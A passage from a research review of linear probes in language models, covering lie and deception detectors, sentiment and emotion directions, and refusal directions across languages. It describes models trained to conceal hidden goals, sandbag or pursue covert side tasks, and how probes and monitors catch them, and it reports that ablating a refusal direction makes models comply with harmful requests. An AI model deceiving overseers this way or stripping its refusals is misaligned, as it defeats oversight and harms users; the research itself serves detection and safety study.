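Some entries are open to dispute. If only sincere assertions count, "taken to be false" becomes "no" for fiction, quotation, sarcasm and role-play. While playing a character, the model may also treat different things as true. The omission row matters because, as *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out, some developers present a probe as a deception detector when it was effectively trained as a lie detector.

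### The true answer and the prescribed answer

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked language models to label statements "True" or "False". One prompt told the model to be honest, another told it to be deceptive, and a third was neutral. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on affirmative statements was 97% under the neutral prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. The deceptive instruction had little effect on Mistral-7B, whose accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%.

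Long and colleagues then trained a separate probe for each prompt to predict the answer that prompt called for. At layer 16 of the Llama model, probes based on the general direction t_G were 83% accurate under the honest prompt, 86% under the neutral one and 79% under the deceptive one. Long and colleagues suggest that the model keeps the facts and reverses its answer in later layers.

Under the deceptive prompt, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the correct one, so reversing the sign of a probe for one gives a probe for the other. The accuracies therefore show that information about truth is still present under this prompt, but not whether the probes detect the truth or the answer the model is about to give. Testing probes trained under the honest prompt on the deceptive one could distinguish the two, as it did with the quirky models, but Long and colleagues report no such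 test.

The deceptive prompt also changed the model's features much more than the neutral one did, especially in layers 10 to 16. This shows that the instruction affects the model's internal state, but such a shift can leave the direction for truth unchanged.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines how a probe trained on honest answers performs in deceptive contexts. If the prescribed answer is always the true one in the training data, "true" and "prescribed" give identical labels, and training on either produces the same probe. In a deceptive context, the labels are opposite. Swapping the two classes turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

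An AUROC of 0.04 for truth is therefore also an AUROC of 0.96 for the prescribed answer, and it is not evidence that the model no longer represents the truth. At the final layer, probes trained only on compliant contexts had an AUROC near zero for truth on deceptive contexts, while probes trained on both kinds of context reached 1.000.

### Probes trained on instructed dishonesty

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, tried to capture the intention to deceive rather than the truth of a statement. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. They prompt the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. They then insert the same statement as the model's reply to both prompts, and train a probe to tell which prompt the statement followed.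 They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe's input might come only from "The blue whale is the", which is not yet true or false.

Since the replies are identical, the probe can't learn to detect false sentences from these labels. It also can't learn to distinguish an intention to deceive from an instruction to deceive, because only the instruction differs.

The probes transferred well to situations in which the model had a motive to lie. AUROCs were above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The original study also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) replicated the work and found an error in the code that set the cut-off. Correcting it reduced the figure to 73.2%. The error didn't affect the AUROCs, because they don't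 depend on the cut-off.

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these probes on harmless text. One was trained on the paired instructions, and the other on role-playing scenarios in which the model had a reason to lie. The paper labelled all the new examples honest, so every detection counted as a false positive.

| Harmless text | Instruction probe | Role-playing probe |
|---|---|---|
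| Sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, counterfactual prompts, reciting an actor's line | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | below 36% | below 36% |

Both probes fire on a game of wrong answers, which misleads nobody, so neither can be detecting only an intention to mislead. Detecting any false claim in the text doesn't fit the results either, because a lie still contains a false claim after it is paraphrased or translated. The concept "the prompt asks for something untrue" fits the instruction probe better. It covers sarcasm, the game and a line that the prompt describes as a fabricated excuse, but not a peasant who says what he believes. This concept is a guess made after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data.

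The alien's low rate is hard to interpret because, in the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so there was no falsehood to detect. The high rates may partly reflect a shifted mean, because sarcasm and acting could raise every score past a cut-off chosen for ordinary conversation. Comparing recited lies with recited truths by AUROC would remove that effect.

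### Probes for particular kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues suspected that no single probe would cover every kind of deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the factual statements only 2.5%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained nearly the same share, 71.0%.

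They conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent and not the content of a statement. The small effect of content is unsurprising, because the honest and deceptive examples contain the same statements. The instructions have a large effect, but it would be equally large if the probes detected compliance with an instruction instead of deceptive intent.

To target particular kinds of deception, Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 types, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. They compared the resulting probes with the original one on ten datasets:

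| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen after testing | 0.797 |

The last figure partly reflects luck in choosing among many probes, but the choice was fairly stable. When Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial data for each type of deception, the matching probe beat the original probe in 12 of 16 cases, though it ranked among the top three in only eight.

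The original probe did worst on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they know to be false. Its AUROC was 0.374, a mild inversion. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a damaging question. The original probe scored the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on "overt lie" instructions scored it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe reacts when the model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. That resembles the expectation-inverted lies discussed earlier, but one example isn't enough to establish that the probe works this way.

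### Lies that nobody asked for

If a probe is trained on lies a model told without being instructed to, "following an instruction to lie" can't explain its success. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares spontaneous and instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt described a situation and stated a relevant fact, and a user then asked about it. In the instructed set, the prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous set, the prompt gave the model only an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged whether the reply was honest.

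| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

The probe trained on spontaneous lies worked almost perfectly on instructed ones, so the two settings share something other than the instruction. The directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, against about 0.01 for unrelated directions. The shared feature could be an intention to mislead, but both sets put the relevant fact in the prompt, so the probe could instead be detecting that the reply contradicts or leaves out that fact.

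The spontaneous probe transferred better than the instructed probe, even after accounting for the different maximum performance possible on each kind of lie. Measured above chance, the spontaneous probe kept over 99% of the performance possible on instructed lies, while the instructed probe kept 87% on spontaneous ones. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, or that the judge's noisier labels made the probe less likely to rely on features specific to one setting. The second explanation fits van den Hurk and Op de Beeck's finding that classifiers can transfer better from noisy data to clean data.

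Classifying the kind of deception transferred less well than detecting deception in general. A classifier trained on instructed replies to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, but over 99% of honest replies. Its cut-off for labelling a reply honest may have been too low, and raising it could correct some of the errors.

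Steering gives some evidence that the model uses the shared part. In spontaneous scenarios where the model had fabricated an answer, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of the replies honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and an average of 35% for random directions. Few scenarios produced fabrications, so these percentages are uncertain.

Models can also be trained to lie, but then it is uncertain which of their false statements should be labeled as lies. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to treat this as true, or it may repeat the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 models whose written reasoning states what they conceal. One assumes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form "allée", but when asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender.

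Cooney and colleagues tested two kinds of activation probe and a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's answers. When they prompted the original models to lie, these detectors had median balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on lies and honest replies) of 0.81 to 0.85. On models trained to lie, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A judge that read the models' written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because they had chosen models whose reasoning states their secrets.

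### Broader training data

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results on seven of those models. They tried to detect "knowing falsehoods", assertions that the model believes to be false, rather than intent. Under this definition, a true statement can count as a lie if the model believes it is false, and misleading omissions are excluded.

They trained probes on FIBS, a collection of 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. In nearly all of them, the transcript or common knowledge is enough to settle whether the last reply is a knowing falsehood. In many, the assistant first answers a question and is then asked something like "Did you answer accurately?" The transcripts cover all four combinations:

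| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Is the reply a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | no |
| Honest | No | yes |
| Deceptive | Yes | yes |
| Deceptive | No | no |

In this crossed dataset, neither the word "yes" nor the honesty of the first answer predicts the label by itself, so a probe has to combine the two. Some probes were linear, and others were small networks that combined information from several layers and tokens.

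The strictest test used models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared each model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. They removed the written reasoning so that the remaining text didn't reveal which denials were false. On five of eight models, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on two models that concealed a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately failed mathematics questions asked in English.

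This is a new kind of falsehood for the probes, because the training transcripts did not depend on a model's hidden goals. But Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor had flagged from the written reasoning, which may have made the remaining cases easier. They also tried a simpler method, appending the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two possible replies. It did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908.

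The score of 0.63 could result from a failure of the probe or of the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the mathematics model may not believe it has the hidden goal at the moment it denies having it. When they put an example of the behaviour in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. That fits their explanation, but the example also makes the denial contradict the transcript, and the probes were trained on lies of that kind. A probe that could detect only contradictions with the transcript would improve in the same way.

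Results from another model suggest that whether a probe flags a denial can depend on context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with free users. The probe easily detected the model's denials of this goal to business customers (AUROC 0.997). It flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. This is arguably correct if the goal is inactive with free users, but it also means that a test can miss a goal if the tester addresses the model as the wrong type of user.

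The probes also worked on agents carrying out a hidden task alongside their assigned one. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. Performance improved with more training data and was still improving when the researchers had used all of it.

### Transfer from a subset of components

Restricting which parts of the activations a probe can use can also improve transfer, even with a narrow training set. Yoo and Skapars (2026) took this approach in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, training on the role-playing scenarios of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They divided the activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them.

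For each target dataset, Yoo and Skapars searched the first 100 components for the subset that transferred best. They used labels from the target to choose components, but only role-playing data to set the probe's weights. They then tested the probe on target examples left out of the search. In a second method, which used no target data, they gave a language model examples from the role-playing data and had it choose the components that seemed relevant to deception in general.

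| Probe | Reporting insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full probe | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels (on average 15 for insider trading and 14 for sandbagging) | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe trained on the target data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The full probe therefore failed even though the role-playing data shared a useful direction with the other datasets. Training had mixed that direction with features that worked only on the role-playing data. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the original probe did not help, and choosing those that best separated the target classes generally did not help either. On sandbagging, the second method scored below chance. A component can separate the classes well in both datasets but have opposite signs in them, which would explain the failure.

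Better transfer doesn't show which concept the components encode. The language model's description of one component that helped on both datasets was "deny/deflect vs provide details", with a note that the component might respond to simple negation. A probe for denials would flag a trader who hides a tip, but also an innocent person who truthfully denies the charge. Yoo and Skapars acknowledge that they didn't test whether the model uses these components.

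### Perfect transfer and a shared template

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained probes on lies about geography, science or history, with 12 facts in each domain. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, each probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on both other domains. But every lie followed a prompt that began "Let's play a fiction game...", while the honest answers followed short, direct questions, so a probe that detected the game prompt would also have scored 1.000 on every domain. Nyoma acknowledges this. The six perfect scores don't make this explanation less likely, because all three domains use the same template.

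In a later experiment in the same study, Nyoma changed the template by collecting a second set of lies from models asked to bluff in a game, then trained probes on one kind of lie and tested them on the other. To compare different models, Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. The average AUROC was 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 between families. The original template can't explain this transfer, but the probes could be detecting that the model was asked to say something untrue, which was the case in both games.

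Prompt length was another possible cue, because the lie prompts were longer. When Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Phi-3's activations were unusually sensitive to the filler, so the filler itself may have caused the drop. A probe trained on English lies also kept its AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German after the same length correction. Filler equalises prompt length but not wording, so if the lie prompts in every language ask for a game, the probe could still be detecting that request.

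## Sentiment across wording, tone and language

The three rival concepts in the film-review example were positive words, the writer's approval and good events. Researchers who find a "sentiment direction" in a real language model have to work out which of these it tracks. Most sentiment datasets don't help, because people usually praise things in positive words.

### A direction from sixty adjectives

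In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. They inserted 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives into a template that began "I thought this movie was". They sorted the activations into two clusters without using labels and took the difference between the cluster centres as the direction. Four other methods, including a difference of means and a logistic probe, gave similar directions, with cosines between 0.73 and 0.99.

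Tigges and colleagues coloured words by their projection on this direction, and the strongest colours made sense even in the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. This suggests that the direction isn't tied to English spelling, but it is only an illustration, and they call this kind of evidence qualitative. Nobody counted how many French words got the wrong colour, and a direction for any of the three rival concepts could colour such a passage sensibly.

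Their negation test separates two of the candidate concepts. They collected 27 examples such as "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it", and projected the negated word's activation onto the same direction at different layers of GPT-2. After the first layer, "fail" and "doubt" were on the negative side. By the tenth, they had moved to the positive side, as had 96% of the examples. A direction for positive words alone would not change sign, so the projection in later layers must depend on the rest of the phrase. Truth probes on negated sentences showed a similar change between early and middle layers. However, "You never fail" both expresses approval and describes something good, so the test can't distinguish those two concepts.

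Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the models use the direction. They paired positive reviews with negative ones and swapped their components along the direction while Pythia-1.4b processed them. The best direction, which they had trained specifically to change the model's output, reversed the model's prediction on 100% of the template reviews but only 53.5% of phrases from real reviews. For the direction from the two clusters, the rate fell from 72.7% to 14.8%.

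This drop could come from how the phrases were matched, so it doesn't show that real reviews involve a different concept. Two template reviews have their sentiment words at the same positions, so a swap replaces one sentiment word with another. Tigges and colleagues could match real phrases only by length, so a swap might replace "dull" with "the". Another experiment avoided this problem by removing the component along the direction from every token at every layer of Pythia-2.8b. On real reviews that the model had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. If guessing gives 50%, the direction accounts for about three quarters of the model's above-chance performance.

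Removing the component only at commas caused about half of that loss, 18 percentage points. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model collects sentiment from earlier words and stores it at punctuation marks. This is more than recognising a positive word where it occurs, but the comma could still hold a running total of positive and negative words rather than the writer's verdict.

Tigges and colleagues doubted that the direction they had found was "truly universal". They suggested that it might be only the largest component shared by several narrower sentiment directions.

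### Changing the situation but not the words

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later ran a test in which the situation changes but the words hardly do. They built directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over short stories about a character who feels it, then subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the main components of variation in neutral text. Each emotion's position along the main direction of variation among the resulting vectors correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant that emotion is.

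They then gave the model a cheerful message from someone who has taken Tylenol and feels great, and changed only the dose, from 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg. The writer is equally happy in both versions, so a direction that tracked positive words or the writer's attitude would be equally active in both. The "terrified" direction showed no systematic difference in early layers, but in late layers it became more active for the higher dose, so those layers must combine the dose with the rest of the message.

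The direction could be tracking the danger or the worried reply the model is about to write. The difference was largest just before the reply, which fits the second explanation. In other conversations, where the user's feelings called for a different emotion in the reply, the emotion directions at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with those at the start of the reply (0.11). Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the directions track whichever emotion is relevant at each point in the text. The label "the writer's attitude" is therefore too simple for a conversation, which has two writers.

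When the user denied feeling an emotion, activation along that emotion's direction fell to near zero in late layers, instead of changing sign as it had with the earlier direction. The two results are compatible because the earlier direction ran from negative to positive, so its ends were opposites. A direction for one emotion has no obvious opposite, since someone who isn't happy need not be sad or angry.

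The dose test is valuable because weaker tests are easy to pass. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the emotion analysis with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to occur with. Averaging them over a story ignores word order and context. The original stories were not public, so Barenholtz used stories another model had written under the same instructions, which forbade naming the emotion. On new topics, the averaged vectors separated each of 12 emotions from the others with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Stories about grief evidently share vocabulary even if the word "grief" never appears. The concept could therefore still be "words that go with this emotion" even when a probe transfers to new topics. As Barenholtz notes, averaged word vectors can't be used to test scenarios such as the Tylenol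 one, where the wording stays nearly constant.

### From feelings to verdicts

If a sentiment direction represents good versus bad feeling in general, a direction built from emotions should also work on reviews. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tested this in two small Qwen2.5 models. They built an emotion direction from comments that people had labelled with eight emotions, subtracting the average for sadness, anger, fear and disgust from the average for joy, love, excitement and gratitude. They compared this direction with a sentiment direction built from labelled texts of the same kind as the test data.

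The table shows how far adding each direction at equal strength shifted the model's preference between the answers "positive" and "negative". The sentiment direction's shift is the upper benchmark for the others.

| Texts | Model size | Emotion direction | Sentiment direction | Emotion as share of sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.5 billion | 0.39 | 0.40 | 99% |
| Tweets | 3 billion | 1.21 | 1.31 | 93% |
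| Film reviews | 0.5 billion | 0.80 | 1.19 | 67% |
| Film reviews | 3 billion | 1.21 | 2.33 | 52% |

On tweets, the emotion direction worked almost as well as the sentiment direction, but on film reviews it had only half to two thirds of the effect. This may be because tweets mostly express feelings, while reviews mostly give verdicts. It could also be because the labelled comments resemble tweets in style. Testing emotional reviews and unemotional tweets would help distinguish these explanations.

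Removing the emotion directions gave a similar pattern. It lowered the two models' accuracy on tweets by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions that changed the size of the activations by the same amount. On film reviews the extra loss was about 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Khan and colleagues caution that the samples also differed in other ways.

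Khan and colleagues cleaned the emotion direction in the table by removing a single component that accounted for over 99% of the variation in neutral text. Before this step, the cosine between the emotion and sentiment directions was only 0.04 to 0.23, and some random directions had a larger effect on the model's answers than the emotion direction did. Afterwards, the cosine was 0.55 to 0.72, and the emotion direction had a larger effect than any of the 50 random ones. Without the cleaning, the results would have looked like evidence that the model represents emotion and sentiment separately.

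*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) reports even broader transfer. Radwan averaged the activations over stories for each of nine emotions and took the direction along which the nine averages varied most. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this direction reached an AUROC of 0.772 on film reviews, or 93% of the performance of a method trained on sentiment labels. If the 93% is a ratio of AUROCs, random guessing would score about 60%. Radwan found a corresponding direction in models of images, sounds and brain recordings, and a classifier trained only on text scores worked on all three. Each model has its own activation space, so the result concerns a shared ordering from unpleasant to pleasant rather than a shared direction.

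### One event in eight tones

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, asked whether the direction stays the same when the tone or the intended reader changes. They had GPT-4o describe 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one. It wrote each version in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers), producing a crossed dataset of 3,536 texts.

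For each event and style, Du and colleagues subtracted the activation of the negative text from that of the positive text. They averaged these differences over 155 events to get a shared sentiment direction, and tested it on 33 other events in versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The average difference over the new events had a cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975 with the shared direction. But removing the shared direction from individual differences left 83% to 91% of their length.

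Both results can hold because the remainders partly cancel in the average, like the word-specific features in the Gemma 4 test. Suppose the differences for two events are (1, 1.73) and (1, −1.73), and the shared direction is (1, 0). Each difference has length 2, and removing the shared part leaves 1.73, or 87%. Yet the average of the two is exactly (1, 0). With 33 events whose remainders point in unrelated directions, the average remainder has a length of about 1.73/√33 = 0.30, so the cosine is

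1 / √(1 + 0.30²) ≈ 0.96

This is within the range that Du and colleagues found, although the example assumes that tone has no effect. Large remainders are unsurprising because "the restaurant told everyone" and "the unclear communication led to waiting" differ in many ways besides sentiment.

The evidence for an effect of tone comes from a separate test in which Du and colleagues averaged the remainders for each tone, then assigned each new remainder to the tone with the closest average. Accuracy was 11 to 36 percentage points above the 95th percentile of results with shuffled tone labels. For audiences, the margin was 5 to 33 points. The difference between positive and negative therefore depends partly on style, and the product term of the two-factor model represents this dependence.

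It is not clear how large the product term is. The high cosines come from averages over all four tones or all four audiences, in which the style-specific parts cancel, so they don't measure how closely the sentiment direction for formal texts matches the one for casual texts. To find out, one could compare those two directions or train a sentiment probe on formal texts and test it on casual ones. The product term may also come from vocabulary, because formal texts use phrases like "inadequately communicated" where texts for children use "didn't tell everyone well".

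In the first of two further tests of the style-specific part, Du and colleagues erased three tone directions from the remainders. Their measures of tone fell to 46–54% of the original values, but barely changed when they erased three random directions instead, so the information about tone is concentrated in a few directions. The test doesn't show that the model uses those directions, because they applied the erasure to recorded activations. The shared sentiment component survived, but this isn't informative because they had removed that component before computing the tone directions.

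In the second test, Llama was asked for a sentence in one tone while a vector for another tone was added. A judge model compared each result with four alternatives, including unsteered text and text steered in a random direction, and chose the result as the better match for the target tone in 92.8% of comparisons. The outcome in the sentence stayed positive or negative as requested in 150 of 152 cases.

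This is good evidence that tone can change without reversing sentiment, but it doesn't test the product term, which represents the interaction between tone and sentiment. Du and colleagues built the steering vector by averaging the positive and negative texts in each tone, which cancels any interaction and leaves the effect of tone alone, the term bB q in the two-factor model. A test of the interaction would add the style-specific remainder itself and check whether the model's judgement of sentiment changes in one tone but not in another.

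### English sentiment in other languages

Translation replaces nearly all the words, so it is a stronger test of whether a direction depends on particular ones. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from lists of single words that people had rated as very pleasant or very unpleasant. One vector used only English words, and another pooled words from 11 languages. They gave three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters neutral openings such as "He turned on the computer" in each language, and steered the continuations towards positive or negative sentiment.

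The table shows how often steering with the English vector succeeded. The last three columns count a continuation only if both its sentiment and its language were right.

| Language | Gemma: right sentiment | Gemma: right language | Gemma: both | Llama: both | Qwen: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 100% | 95% | 66% | 45% |
| German | 92% | 98% | 91% | 54% | 45% |
| Chinese | 91% | 94% | 87% | 34% | 53% |
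| Indonesian | 91% | 90% | 82% | 39% | 43% |
| Icelandic | 64% | 98% | 62% | 20% | 12% |
| Hausa | 61% | 90% | 55% | 9% | 2% |
| Javanese | 63% | 66% | 38% | 5% | 10% |
| Sundanese | 57% | 50% | 26% | 8% | 5% |

The English vector transferred well to German, Chinese and Indonesian in Gemma, so it doesn't depend on English words. It was much weaker in languages with less training data. In Icelandic and Hausa, Gemma usually kept to the right language but often missed the sentiment. In Javanese and Sundanese, it also often switched language. To know whether the vector caused the switching, we would need to measure how often it happens without steering.

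Weak knowledge of the language plausibly explains much of the decline. Qwen, which specialises in Chinese, responded better to the English vector in Chinese than in English. Adding words from the target languages also helped only a little. With the pooled vector, Gemma's success rate rose from 55% to 59% in Hausa and from 62% to 67% in Icelandic, and it stayed at 38% in Javanese. If the main problem had been that the vector came from English, the pooled vector should have helped more.

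Laurent and colleagues computed a vector from Javanese alone but used it only to compare directions, so the study lacks a control that steers Javanese text with that vector. The failures would be evidence of a different sentiment direction in Javanese only if the Javanese vector steered this text much better than the English vector did.

Comparing directions can't replace this control. The English and Javanese vectors had a cosine of at least 0.91 in every model, which suggests that the model uses the same direction in both languages. However, Laurent and colleagues steered with only a small selection of each vector's entries, because adding whole vectors produced gibberish. In Gemma, the selected part was roughly a twentieth as long as the whole vector, so the selected parts could differ considerably even if the whole vectors are almost parallel. The non-English word lists were also machine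 translations of the English list and kept its ratings, so they can't show which words Javanese speakers would rate differently.

The vector's strength may also matter. The Javanese vector was much shorter than the English one, so the same push is larger relative to the usual differences between Javanese words. At high strengths, the English vector often reduced the output to meaningless repetition. In Hausa, shortening the English vector to the length of the pooled vector raised Gemma's success rate from 54.6% to 56.1%, compared with 58.9% for the pooled vector. Length explains part of the small difference between the two vectors, but not the large gap between Hausa and English.

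Some of the low scores may also be measurement errors. GPT-4.1 judged the sentiment of the continuations, and a human annotator agreed with about 97% of its labels in English but only 78% in Javanese. GPT-4.1 was told to label a text positive if it described a situation as good, safe or satisfying, openly or by implication, so we can't tell from successful steering whether the vector changed the writer's attitude or the events in the story.

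*Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) also reports weaker transfer to Hindi, a language with less training data. Accuracy after steering typically exceeded 85% for most emotions, with particularly strong results in French, German and Italian. In Hindi, steering worked well for many emotions but not all.

*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports transfer across languages for vectors that make a model perform emotion recognition without worked examples in the prompt. These vectors represent the task rather than an emotion. A model could use the same task vector in English and Hindi while encoding joy along a different direction in each, so this result doesn't establish a shared direction for sentiment.

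## Refusal directions across languages, and refusal versus harmfulness

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction in each chat model that controls refusal. They computed it by subtracting the model's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean activation on harmful ones. Removing the direction mostly stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests too.

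A refusal direction could represent at least two concepts, "this request is harmful" or "I am going to refuse", because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Testing the direction in other languages can show whether it depends on English, but it can't separate the two concepts, because a translated request is still harmful and the model usually still refuses it.

### Transfer among fourteen languages

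Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages. To measure each model's compliance rate, the share of 572 harmful requests it answered, they translated its replies back into English and judged them with an automatic classifier. The table gives this rate for five of the languages before any intervention.

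| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Wang and colleagues then removed the English direction while the models processed requests in the other languages, and compliance rose substantially in all of them, so the direction doesn't depend on English words. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai requests worked about as well, bringing compliance close to 90% or higher in every language where the models normally refuse.

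Yoruba was the exception, because a direction computed from Yoruba requests transferred poorly to most other languages. It transferred somewhat better in Gemma, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba. Removing the English direction still affected Yoruba requests, raising Gemma's compliance with them from 57% to 87%.

Wang and colleagues limit their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, and they highlight compliance rates above 10%. Qwen's compliance rate exceeds 10% in ten of the 14 languages, including German and Thai, yet its German and Thai refusal directions transferred well. A direction can therefore transfer even if the model doesn't refuse very reliably in that language. The failures occurred in Yoruba, where models seldom refuse. Because the study included only one such language, something peculiar to Yoruba could have caused them.

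### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added three languages with little training data and repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language, and Tajik is close to Persian but is written in Cyrillic. Before any intervention, the model complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik, compared with 4.9% in English and 61.5% in Yoruba.

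High baselines leave little room for an increase. Ivanova therefore calculates the share of the remaining headroom that removing a direction closes:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

A value of 1 means the model stopped refusing altogether, and 0 means compliance didn't change. In the table, each row is the source of the direction and each column is the language of the requests. The number in brackets is Δ.

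| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

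Two results show how a ceiling effect can look like transfer. When Ivanova removed the Belarusian direction, the model's compliance with English requests rose from 4.9% to 93.2%, which is 93% of the possible increase. When she removed the Tajik direction, compliance with Tajik requests stayed at 92.0%. Removing a direction unrelated to refusal would also have left Tajik compliance at 92%.

Raw rates can also hide real transfer. The Tajik direction's rate on English requests, 33.2%, is one of the lowest in the table, but it is an increase of 28 percentage points.

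The formula is imprecise when the headroom is small. Ivanova gives a 95% interval of 89.9% to 94.1% for the Tajik direction on Tajik requests. With a headroom of eight points, Δ could be anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.26, even if the baseline is exact. The Belarusian direction's Δ of 0.13 on Bashkir is just as uncertain.

The Bashkir and Tajik directions transfer to other languages, but weakly and unevenly. The Tajik direction closed 63% of the headroom in Belarusian and 30% in English, and the Bashkir direction closed about a quarter in Belarusian. The intervals for all three lie far above the baselines, so Ivanova's conclusion that neither direction reliably changes refusals in any language is too strong for these cases.

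### Why the Bashkir and Tajik directions transfer badly

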